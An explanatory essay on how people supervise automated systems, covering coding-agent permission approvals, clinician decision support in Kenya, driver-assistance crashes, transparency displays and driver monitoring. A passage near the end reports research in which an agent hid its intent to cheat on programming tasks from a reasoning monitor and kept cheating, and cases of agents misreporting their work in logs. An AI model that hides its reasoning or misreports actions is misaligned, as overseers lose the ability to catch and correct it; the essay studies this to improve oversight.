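Neither reading shows whether people interrupt at the right moments. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't include mistakes nobody noticed. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

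People were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Supervision therefore depends partly on the agent stopping at the right moments, which Anthropic concedes it may not do.

People are also supervising for long periods. A later analysis by Anthropic found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds.

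Newer figures suggest that step-by-step approval is a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate may be reasonable, because most commands are safe. To test whether users catch dangerous ones, the company had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

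In auto mode, an automatic check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Adding the testers' judgement would have raised this only to 89.6%, because they caught just six of the 116 commands that the check missed. The testers did worse on those 116 commands than on the rest, whereas a supervisor who catches few dangers is still valuable if they are the ones the machine misses.

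Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers weren't working on projects they cared about. The 89% also doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks something harmless.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

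Auto mode is in effect a guardian for an autopilot, with one machine checking another. The person no longer has to approve each command but must still judge whether the finished work is what they wanted.

### Does supervising make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them. Users have to pursue their own goal while checking an agent that produces plans and output faster than they can read them. They tire and begin to approve by habit. They also lose skills they no longer practise, as Bainbridge feared plant operators would, and beginners may never acquire those skills.

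Language models add a feedback loop that could make the machine's behaviour worse too. Developers train and evaluate models partly on whether users approve of their output. If tired users approve anything that reads well, training could reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Later users would then have even less reason to look closely.

Some of their remedies are meant to keep people thinking, such as having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Others don't depend on the reviewer's judgement in the moment. An employer can schedule breaks, have people regularly do the task without AI, or plant known errors to check whether reviewers still catch them.

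The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands after many requests, as we would expect from fatigue, although people who got through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of people using AI rather than supervising it. One study, for example, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it didn't test whether they became worse at finding mistakes.

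Frequent users of agents did not miss more defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, which counts against the idea that months of working with agents damage people's judgement. But the study was small, and the frequent users may have been better programmers to start with. The improvement in the second round also counts against the idea, because it suggests that supervisors can get better if they find out what they missed, though in ordinary work they often don't find out. The feedback loop is still a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

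One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests some adaptation but doesn't show how effective it is.

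Another objection is that better explanations and displays of the agent's activity will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these will help, but point out that explanations also take attention to read and can make people trust a wrong answer more. Better software can't help a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't understand the work.

The last objection is that better-aligned agents will make human supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated agents reliable enough for that, and that training on people's approval can't produce them if the approval is careless. But human approval can become pointless even if agents are imperfect, because an automatic check only has to do better than a tired person. Anthropic's test suggests that it already does for clearly dangerous commands.

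A check for dangerous actions wouldn't catch the missing refunds, because code that adds up a bill incorrectly isn't destructive. A person or other software has to compare the code with what the customer was supposed to pay. The case for human review is therefore much stronger for the finished work than for each command.

### A model that checks the clinician

Communications of the ACM gives spelling and grammar checkers as everyday examples of machines that monitor people. AI Consult, used in Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, similarly checks clinicians' decisions, which can harm patients. Clinicians using the earlier version had to press a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made AI Consult run automatically in the background.

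Timing mattered even though nobody had to take over control suddenly. Penda tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable changing it. Penda solved this by cutting the average response time to under three seconds and running the check whenever the clinician moved on from a field in the record. It added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting in case a warning appeared. It also relaxed the rules for red alerts, which had been appearing for gaps in the patient's history that a busy clinic could not realistically fill.

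Penda randomly divided the staff of each clinic, and Korom and colleagues compared the 57 clinicians who had the tool with the 49 who didn't. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The reductions Korom and colleagues report imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

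These error rates make false alarms less of a problem than they are on the road. The doctors found a treatment error in about half of all visits, so a warning is much more likely to be right.

Care may have improved less than the records did, because the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes and the doctors rating the visits had only those notes to judge. Two doctors who rated the same visit also agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powers the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

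The software also ran silently for the group without the tool, so the researchers could count the red alerts those clinicians would have received. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing the alerts made little difference. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, which could have been chance.

Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues to coach the others and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. The 13% reduction in treatment errors comes from this later period. Coaching probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable.

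Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which at least one type of check came back red the first time fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, but stayed between 45% and 50% without it. This is the opposite of the decline Mitchell and colleagues fear, perhaps because clinicians were still doing the work and got feedback on it within seconds. Some may just have learned to write notes that avoided red alerts.

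Korom and colleagues judged one death in each group potentially preventable with correct use of the tool. A young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the silent version raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died after red alerts recommended giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not appear reliably that early in the study. Korom and colleagues found no case in the clinics' safety reports where the tool's advice actively caused harm.

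### The later trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports the randomised trial that followed. Within 14 days, there were 102 treatment failures among 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 among 4,654 whose clinicians didn't (2.0%). Treatment failures included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care and dying.

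WNYC reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The decrease appears only after adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, and the plausible range is from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. A co-author told WNYC that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

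Independent Kenyan doctors again judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The doctors considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Clinicians had ignored the advice completely in 232 cases, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified responses. Many clinicians evidently read the alert and acted on it, but did too little. Unlike the earlier study, this trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool.

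A clinical officer told WNYC that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they were seldom wrong. This may help explain why clinicians often did only part of what the tool recommended.

### What a guardian that only advises can avoid

The supervisor of a coding agent has to check all of its work, because nothing shows where a silent defect is. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent about five minutes longer on the tasks where they recognised such a defect. A guardian can direct the person's attention to the doubtful cases. In the earlier Penda study, the typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, but most of the difference came from visits in which the software ran many checks.

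Three extra minutes per consultation would mean at least one fewer patient an hour for a clinician who sees five or six, as some at Penda do. But in the later trial the typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool may add little time once clinicians are used to it. It might also have added little because they didn't act on all the advice.

The checkers in the two arrangements also miss different errors. A programmer may not think of the test that would expose a defect, even when they know what the program is for. AI Consult applies the same checks to every record but can't examine the patient. In the earlier study, the doctors found an error in 21% of the diagnoses and 34% of the treatments that ended with a green tick. Clinicians who take the tick as proof that there is no error are relying on a machine they haven't checked, much like the complacent supervisor of an autopilot.

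A guardian that only advises avoids some of the dangers of one that takes over, because clinicians can reject bad advice. The 1,000 red alerts that the doctors reviewed included 42 recommendations they considered unsafe or inappropriate, and the software would have imposed these if it had been able to enforce its alerts.

But clinicians did not fully follow the advice in 805 of those cases, although most of it was sound. In the steering experiment with hidden obstacles, drivers held the wheel against a guardian that had detected something they couldn't see. Advice avoids this physical struggle, but people can still refuse it. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better, which could reduce the 4% of bad advice and catch some of the errors that now get a green tick. Better reasoning won't necessarily make clinicians act on the good advice they already receive.

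## What the person must know about the machine

Suppose a car with hands-free partial automation is travelling at 70 miles per hour towards a truck stopped in its lane, and the car's software has not detected the truck. The driver can prevent a crash only if they realise in time that the car isn't going to brake.

Real crashes have followed this pattern. In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free system, hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio at 74 miles per hour, killing the Honda's driver. Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation* reports that neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away, and that the driver had been looking at the infotainment display just before the impact. The Honda may have been hard to see, since a witness said its tail lights and hazard lights weren't working, according to Newsday.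 About a week later, another Ford using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles in Philadelphia, and two people died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) concluded that the drivers' over-reliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the regulator is also looking into another company's driver-assistance system after five crashes into stopped vehicles.

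### What the car could tell its driver

Researchers have drawn up several lists of what an AI system should show the person overseeing it, and the National Academies committee compared them. Most include the system's current state and mode, its goals and its plans. Other common items are its reasons, its limits, its confidence and what it will do next. The table applies these items to the car that failed to detect the truck.

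| What the driver needs to know | What it would mean in this case |
|---|---|
| What the car has detected and missed | The display shows an empty lane where the driver can see a truck |
| What the car is trying to do, and why | It is holding 70 miles per hour because it has found nothing to slow down for |
| What it will do next | It will carry on at the same speed |
| How sure it is | It may be very sure that the lane is clear |
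| Where its competence ends | It may not respond to stationary vehicles at motorway speeds |
| Which mode it is in | It is steering and controlling speed, but the driver is responsible for spotting hazards |

Knowing what the car has detected and which mode it is in helps the driver perceive the situation. Knowing the car's reasons and limits helps the driver understand the situation, and knowing its next action and confidence helps the driver predict what will happen.

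Most of this information comes from the car's own picture of the road, which is wrong when the car misses a truck. The car can't report what it has missed, so the driver has to compare the display with the road and notice that the truck isn't on the display. The driver can already see the truck, but the display shows that the car hasn't detected it. That would have been valuable on the Volvo test track, where drivers looked straight at an obstacle and trusted the car to deal with it.

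The car's confidence is the least reliable item in the table. The National Academies committee describes a model by Endsley and Jones that separates uncertainty about the data, about what the data mean, about what will happen next and about whether an action will work. A dirty camera creates the first kind, which a car may be able to detect. But if the camera is clean and the software has classified the truck as part of the background, the car might not detect any uncertainty to report. The committee wants more research on showing people when a system is near its limits, particularly when the system can't recognise those limits.

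Drivers can learn the limits in advance, without relying on the car to detect anything. But the Volvo drivers had learned about their car's limits, and some still crashed.

Showing the driver less-processed data might help. Toyota Research Institute's *TRI Demonstrates Progress in Advanced Technology Research* describes an experimental screen that displayed a cloud of points showing everything the car's sensors picked up. A truck the software failed to recognise might still appear as a clump of points. But the driver would have to look away from the road to find it, and then work out what the points were.

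### A model of transparency

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) turned the three levels of situation awareness into a guide for designing displays. At level 1 of their model, the machine shows its current state, goals and plans. Level 2 adds the machine's reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds what the machine expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is.

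For the car, a level 1 display might show a clear lane and a set speed of 70. At level 2, it would add that the car is keeping this speed because no vehicle is within range. At level 3, it would show a prediction that the car will hold the speed for the next ten seconds.

A person's situation awareness builds from one level to the next, but the levels of the transparency model are independent, according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018). A designer can therefore show a prediction without the reasoning behind it. For the driver approaching the truck, the message "not braking" would probably be more useful than an explanation of how the car decided that.

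### Do people catch more of the machine's mistakes?

The most encouraging result comes from a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues. Participants managed a group of unmanned vehicles defending a military base, while a software agent recommended plans that were sometimes wrong. The National Academies committee reports that showing participants the agent's reasoning along with the basic plan increased correct acceptances by 11% and correct rejections by 12%. Also showing the agent's projections and uncertainty increased correct acceptances by another 2% and correct rejections by another 14%. Participants also trusted the agent more, and their workload and response times didn't increase.

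In a later version of the experiment, people again performed best with the fullest display, but they took longer to respond. Their workload still didn't increase.

The results in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) were less reassuring. In the study, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, a fuller display showed how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had included.

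With the fuller display, people accepted 91% of the correct recommendations, up from 86%. But they rejected 73% of the wrong ones, up from 72%, which was not a significant change. Over 100 missions, this works out to about four more correct choices, nearly all of them cases where the program was right. People still accepted about seven wrong recommendations. They also decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the program more.

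The form of the errors may be part of the explanation. When the program overlooked a relevant condition, the graph left out that condition's symbol, so people had to notice that something was missing, as the driver would with the truck. Mercado's results show that displays can help people reject bad advice, but Tatasciore and colleagues had found a similar bias towards agreement in their earlier work. They also cite a study in which a more transparent display made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

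Half of the students also saw the program's confidence ratings. These were accurate, since the program was right in 90% of the cases it marked "highly confident" and 60% of those it marked "somewhat confident". Yet the students who saw the ratings made no better choices overall. They rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations marked "somewhat confident", but only 64% of those marked "highly confident". The ratings therefore made people more suspicious of doubtful recommendations but less suspicious of confident mistakes. Similarly, a driver could be less likely to brake if the car showed high confidence that the lane was clear.

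More detail can also cancel out the benefit of an explanation. In experiments, a program called RoboLeader guided a convoy of robotic vehicles and recommended route changes to people. It gave them no reason, a short reason such as "dense fog ahead", or the reason and the age of the information. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that the short reason made people less complacent and improved their choices. When the age of the information was added, performance fell back to roughly the level seen with no explanation. People may not have known how an hour-old fog report should affect their choice.

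In a second RoboLeader experiment, where people had information about both routes, the explanations helped little. They seemed to harm the performance of people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency. These people may have used the explanation as a reason not to look at the routes themselves.

### Where the information appears

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found that transparency generally helped, though the results for situation awareness were mixed. Only two experiments found an increase in workload. But 12 of the 17 used students or other people who didn't do the job for a living.

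Some of the review's best evidence from professionals comes from three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear plant operators. When the displays showed the automation's activity beside the pump or valve it was controlling, operators responded faster to faults and detected more deviations from normal conditions. They also found the work less complex.

In another experiment, a single automated agent started up the whole plant, and separate screens showed what it had done and would do next. Operators with these screens detected fewer deviations than those without them, and checked the plant's readings less. The automation also differed, so where the information appeared may not be the only reason. But operators can't read about the agent and watch the plant at the same time. A car that explained its decisions on a central screen could also draw the driver's eyes away from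 the truck.

### Mode confusion

People can misunderstand what the machine is doing even when its display is accurate. In *mode confusion*, the person believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another, and so expects it to do something it won't.

On 6 July 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 were approaching San Francisco too high in a Boeing 777. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that would have made the plane climb towards a previously set altitude. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally controls the plane's speed, into a "hold" mode, which left the engines at idle. The NTSB found that the pilot had unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, and he expected the system to keep the plane from getting too slow.

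The speed fell from the intended 137 knots to about 103. The crew didn't begin to abort the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the plane could no longer climb away. It hit a seawall, and three of the 307 people on board died.

The cockpit display had shown "HOLD" throughout the final descent. The word named the mode but didn't make it obvious that nothing was maintaining the plane's speed. The crew could see their speed too, but they didn't respond in time. The NTSB also criticised the complexity of the automation, and how Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training explained it.

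The label "hands-free mode on" has the same weakness. The driver approaching the truck can learn from it what the car is doing, but not that spotting hazards is still the driver's job. A better label would name the task left to the person.

### Displays for supervising software agents

Someone returning to an AI agent after ten minutes has time to read an explanation, but it may be far too long. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people could check Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its standard display lists every action, with summaries and screenshots.

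In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it instead. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. A *flowchart* showed the sequence of actions. A *citation* summary explained the answer in text, with links to the evidence. A *specification* listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example, that the family wouldn't bring guests. People could also open the full record.

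People identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. These figures are only suggestive, because each summary came with different tasks and the specification took the longest to use. When people explained their mistakes, they often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website and looked up a price, but not that it read the wrong line.

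Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that combined the specification with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking a requirement took the person to the evidence. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with this display and four with the standard one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages the study reported.

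| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people stopped rejecting correct answers. They caught exactly as many errors as before. Tatasciore and colleagues found something similar with a very different machine. The new display saved some time, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

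The rise in confidence is more worrying, because a person who is sure of a wrong answer has less reason to check it again. The green ticks may have contributed. The new display made the agent's account easier to read but no more accurate, because the researchers made the annotations by hand from that account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick.

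Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new display. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

The list of assumptions seems the most promising part of the design. In the first study, only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. A log of the agent's actions doesn't make such a choice stand out, because the agent made it by leaving a box unticked. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. Listing assumptions and reporting failed searches are both attempts to show people what is absent, like the missing truck.

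### Can a supervisor trust the machine's stated reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out things that influenced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. Among cases where the model switched to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

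Those models are now old, and the percentages may differ for current ones. Stated reasoning can also be useful even when it is incomplete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that a second model was much better at catching an agent cheating on programming tasks when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they trained the agent not to reveal its intention to cheat, it learned to hide that intention and kept cheating.

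A problem in the stated reasoning therefore gives a supervisor good reason to look further, but reasoning that looks sound is much weaker evidence that the work is sound.

Even a plain record of actions can be wrong. In the 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one person was using an agent to order a pizza with side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the person believed it, but the cart contained only two. The person could have found the error by looking at the cart, but not by rereading the log. A display for supervisors should show this kind of outside evidence next to the agent's account wherever possible.

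### What a person needs to know about a guardian

A driver with a guardian needs to know when the machine has acted, why, and what it won't catch. They don't need a running account of what it is doing, because they are already watching the road and steering.

If a car brakes by itself and the driver doesn't realise that the guardian did it, they may think the car is faulty or press the accelerator. Drivers most need to know why the guardian intervened when it has detected something they can't see. In the steering experiment with hidden obstacles, many drivers held the wheel against the guardian. They could tell from the force on the wheel which way it was steering, but not that there was an obstacle.

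When a guardian has a second or less to act, there is no time for an explanation. The National Academies committee distinguishes a display that shows what a system is doing now from an explanation that people study later, when they are less busy. As it intervenes, a guardian could show a symbol or play a sound that the driver has learned to associate with an obstacle. Once the car is safe, it could show a picture of what it detected, so that the driver can judge whether the intervention was right and is less likely to fight the next one. When there is more time, the guardian can warn the driver before intervening. Toyota's research institute demonstrated a version of Guardian that warned a distracted or drowsy driver about a bend, and braked and steered only if the driver didn't react.

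People have few chances to learn what a guardian won't catch. Someone who uses an autopilot sees it working every day and may discover some of its weaknesses, but emergency braking might act only once in several years. When it doesn't act, the driver can't tell whether there is no danger or the system has failed to detect it. The junction crashes in AAA's tests of 2026 models exposed a weakness that owners would probably never have discovered in ordinary driving. The green tick in AI Consult is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean either that there is no problem or that the system missed one.

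Even expert users may come to expect too much of the machine. The National Academies committee warns that the Air Force's ground collision system, although it has saved lives, may make pilots more complacent.

A car that offers both arrangements adds a dangerous form of mode confusion. Toyota's research institute gave Guardian and Chauffeur a common set of screens, coloured lights and sounds, which should make them easier to learn. But a driver who thinks Chauffeur is on when only Guardian is on may let go of the wheel, leaving nobody driving. The signals for the two modes have to be consistent but easy to tell apart.

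### Is transparency enough?

The experiments give some support to the idea that people supervise a machine better when they are shown what it is doing. But the information helps only if they notice it, understand it and receive it early enough to act.

As the National Academies committee points out, transparency helps only once the person's attention is on the system. The BlueCruise crashes show how it can fail without that attention. A better picture of the road on the instrument panel could have helped in the San Antonio crash only if the driver had looked at it. The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash to a driver who was impaired by alcohol and distracted, probably by a phone. It asked for better detection of distracted drivers, and for changes to BlueCruise that would reduce speeding and keep drivers attentive.

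Getting someone's attention doesn't guarantee that they will understand. The participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* studied the agent's work closely and still accepted almost half of its wrong answers. The pilots of Flight 214 misunderstood what their automation was doing even though they had a correct mode display in front of them.

At 70 miles per hour, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 61 metres to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels another 47 metres first, so they need to realise about 3.5 seconds before hitting the truck that the car won't brake. If they have to look up from a screen, find the truck and work out that the car hasn't detected it, they might take four seconds to react. They would then have to start about six seconds before impact, when the truck is still 186 metres away.

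A reviewer of AI-written code has no such deadline, so they can look for outside evidence, such as the result of a refund test, instead of relying on the agent's description of its work.

The person must also be able to act on what they know. The National Academies committee cites five conditions for meaningful human control that Boardman and Butcher drew up for a NATO working group. The person must understand the situation and be able to predict how the system will behave, and a good display can help with both. They must also be free to choose, have time to step in and be able to change what the system does. For example, a driver who knows that the car has not detected the truck still needs brakes that respond and enough road to stop.

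## What the machine must know about the person

Both a guardian and an autopilot need information about the driver that sensors watching only the road can't provide. For example, a car may start to drift across a lane line when nobody has signalled. If the driver is steering, the guardian has to determine whether they are changing lanes on purpose or have stopped paying attention. If the autopilot is steering and has lost track of the lane, it has to determine whether the driver is ready to take over.

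The machine has to estimate the person's *attention* (what they are looking at and thinking about), their *intent* (what they are trying to do) and their *ability* (how well they can do it at the moment). A person can have some of these without the others. A drunk driver may watch the road closely and try to stay in lane, but be unable to.

Fridman (2019) argued in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems* that a car that shares the driving needs "exceptional" sensing of its driver but only "good" perception of the road, while a fully driverless car needs the reverse. The driver can make up for gaps in the car's perception only while paying attention, so the car must be able to tell whether they are. Fridman's prototype estimated where the driver was looking, how mentally busy they were and what they were doing, 30 times a second.

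### How a car monitors its driver

The simplest monitor is a sensor that measures how hard the driver twists the steering wheel. Resting hands move the wheel slightly, so a long period without torque suggests that nobody is holding it. But the sensor can't detect where the driver is looking.

A car needs a camera pointed at the driver's face to tell where the driver is looking. Software estimates the direction of the head and eyes, then works out which region the driver is looking at, such as the windscreen, a mirror or their lap. Euro NCAP, a European safety body that scores new cars, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns, from "lizard" movements, in which only the eyes do, in its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). A system that tracks only the head will miss a driver who faces forward while reading a phone in their lap.

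Under the protocol, a driver counts as distracted after looking away from the road for three to four seconds at once, or after shorter glances that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The camera has to work in daylight and near darkness, with any skin tone, and with a face mask or a long beard. It may fail if the driver wears very dark sunglasses, but the car must then tell the driver within 10 seconds. Carmakers supply much of the evidence, and a laboratory makes spot checks.

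Shu (2026) reports in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* that every new car sold in the EU must now be able to warn a distracted driver.

In the US, IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes tests of driver monitoring in 14 partial automation systems. Engineers covered the camera lens, hid the driver's face, and had the driver look down or let go of the wheel. In hands-free cars, the driver also held a foam block the size of a phone. No system passed every test. BMW's did not react to a covered lens or a hidden face, and Mercedes-Benz's had no driver camera. IIHS's *partial automation safeguards* lists the driver monitoring ratings: no system was "good", two were "acceptable", four "marginal" and eight "poor". The cars were from model years 2021 to 2024, so newer ones may do better.

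Both acceptable systems were Ford's, and one was BlueCruise, which was in use in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. It warned the driver immediately when the engineers covered the lens or the driver's face, but it didn't detect that the driver's hands were full.

Even a monitor that works perfectly may warn the driver too late. A driver who looks down five seconds before reaching a stopped truck would get a warning with one or two seconds left, but at 70 miles per hour they need about 3.5 seconds to react and stop. Monitoring is therefore more useful if it also changes what the car does. When a driver looks at a phone or the central screen, Euro NCAP gives half of the available points for a warning and half for making the car's collision-avoidance and lane systems more sensitive. For long looks at a mirror, all the points are for the extra sensitivity, presumably because drivers would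 hate getting a warning whenever they checked their mirrors.

### Comparing a pilot's gaze with the machine's

A camera can show where someone is looking but not whether they have understood what they see. Some of the Volvo drivers on the test track looked straight at the obstacle and hit it. In the study of silent coding defects, eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish good oversight from bad.

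Air-Guardian, a system developed at MIT, checks whether a pilot is looking in the right place. In *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to fly a simulated plane by imitating two hours of expert flying. For each image the network receives, the system computes a *saliency map*, which shows how much each part of the image influenced the network's command. It then finds the map's centre by averaging the pixels' positions, weighted by their influence. An eye tracker measures where the pilot is looking, and the network takes over if the pilot's gaze is more than a set distance from that centre.

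Six people with no training in the task flew through a simulated canyon, ten times with the guardian and ten times without. The collision rate was 46% when they flew alone and 23% with the guardian. In a second experiment, six people flew a real drone towards a red camping chair. With the guardian, their top speed was about 30% lower on average, and they strayed about 17% less from the straight line to the chair.

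These results don't show that comparing gazes caused the improvement. The people in the simulator were novices and the network had learned from experts, so giving it control at random moments might also have prevented crashes. The main drone results appear to use the saliency map of a second network trained to imitate a pilot, rather than the pilots' real gaze. A better test would compare Air-Guardian with a guardian that took over just as often but without using the pilot's gaze.

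The method is appealing because it can act early. A safety filter acts only after a dangerous command, and a pilot's gaze may wander well before that. But a difference in gaze doesn't show whether the pilot or the network is wrong. A pilot who spots a hazard the network has missed will look away from where the network is focused, and the system could then take control just when the pilot is needed most.

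A pilot can also look at the right obstacle and still steer into it. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that Air-Guardian can't guarantee safety unless it also checks the pilot's commands when the two gazes agree, and suggest adding safety constraints. According to MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation*, users also suggested adding an indicator, such as a bar, to show when the guardian takes control.

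### Inferring a goal from movement

People rarely tell a machine what they are trying to do, but their movements give clues. Suppose someone is steering a robot hand that is 50 cm from each of two cups, and the cups are 60 cm apart. The person moves the hand 25 cm straight towards the left cup. This is the shortest route to the left cup, but if they want the right cup, they still have 49 cm to go, so their whole journey will be 74 cm instead of 50. This detour makes the right cup a less likely goal.

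Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation*, used Bayes' rule to turn this idea into probabilities. In a simplified form, the probability of each goal after a movement is proportional to

(probability before the movement) × e^(−detour/s),

where s is a distance that sets how strongly a detour counts against a goal. The computer calculates this for every goal and scales the results so that they add up to 1. The table uses an s of 10 cm. In the last column, the person has chosen the right cup nine times out of ten in the past, so the left cup starts at 10%.

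| Distance moved towards the left cup | Detour if the goal is the right cup | Probability of the left cup, starting at 50% | Probability of the left cup, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 cm | 50% | 10% |
| 5 cm | 4 cm | 59% | 14% |
| 10 cm | 8 cm | 69% | 20% |
| 25 cm | 24 cm | 92% | 56% |

Knowing a person's habits helps when they do the usual thing but slows the machine down when they don't. Choosing s involves a similar trade-off. With an s of 1 cm, the probability of the left cup would jump from 50% to 98% after only 5 cm, so a brief wobble could mislead the machine. With an s of 1 metre, it would reach only 56% after 25 cm, and the help might come too late.

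The method also assumes that the machine has a complete list of the possible goals. If the person wants a third cup that the camera hasn't detected, the machine will divide the probability between the other two.

### The brain-controlled arm

Muelling and colleagues developed their method for a robotic arm controlled by paralysed people through electrodes in their brains. This appears to be the work Pratt described in his 2016 keynote, when he said a woman succeeded every time with the computer's help and couldn't tell when the help was on. The published results are less impressive on both points.

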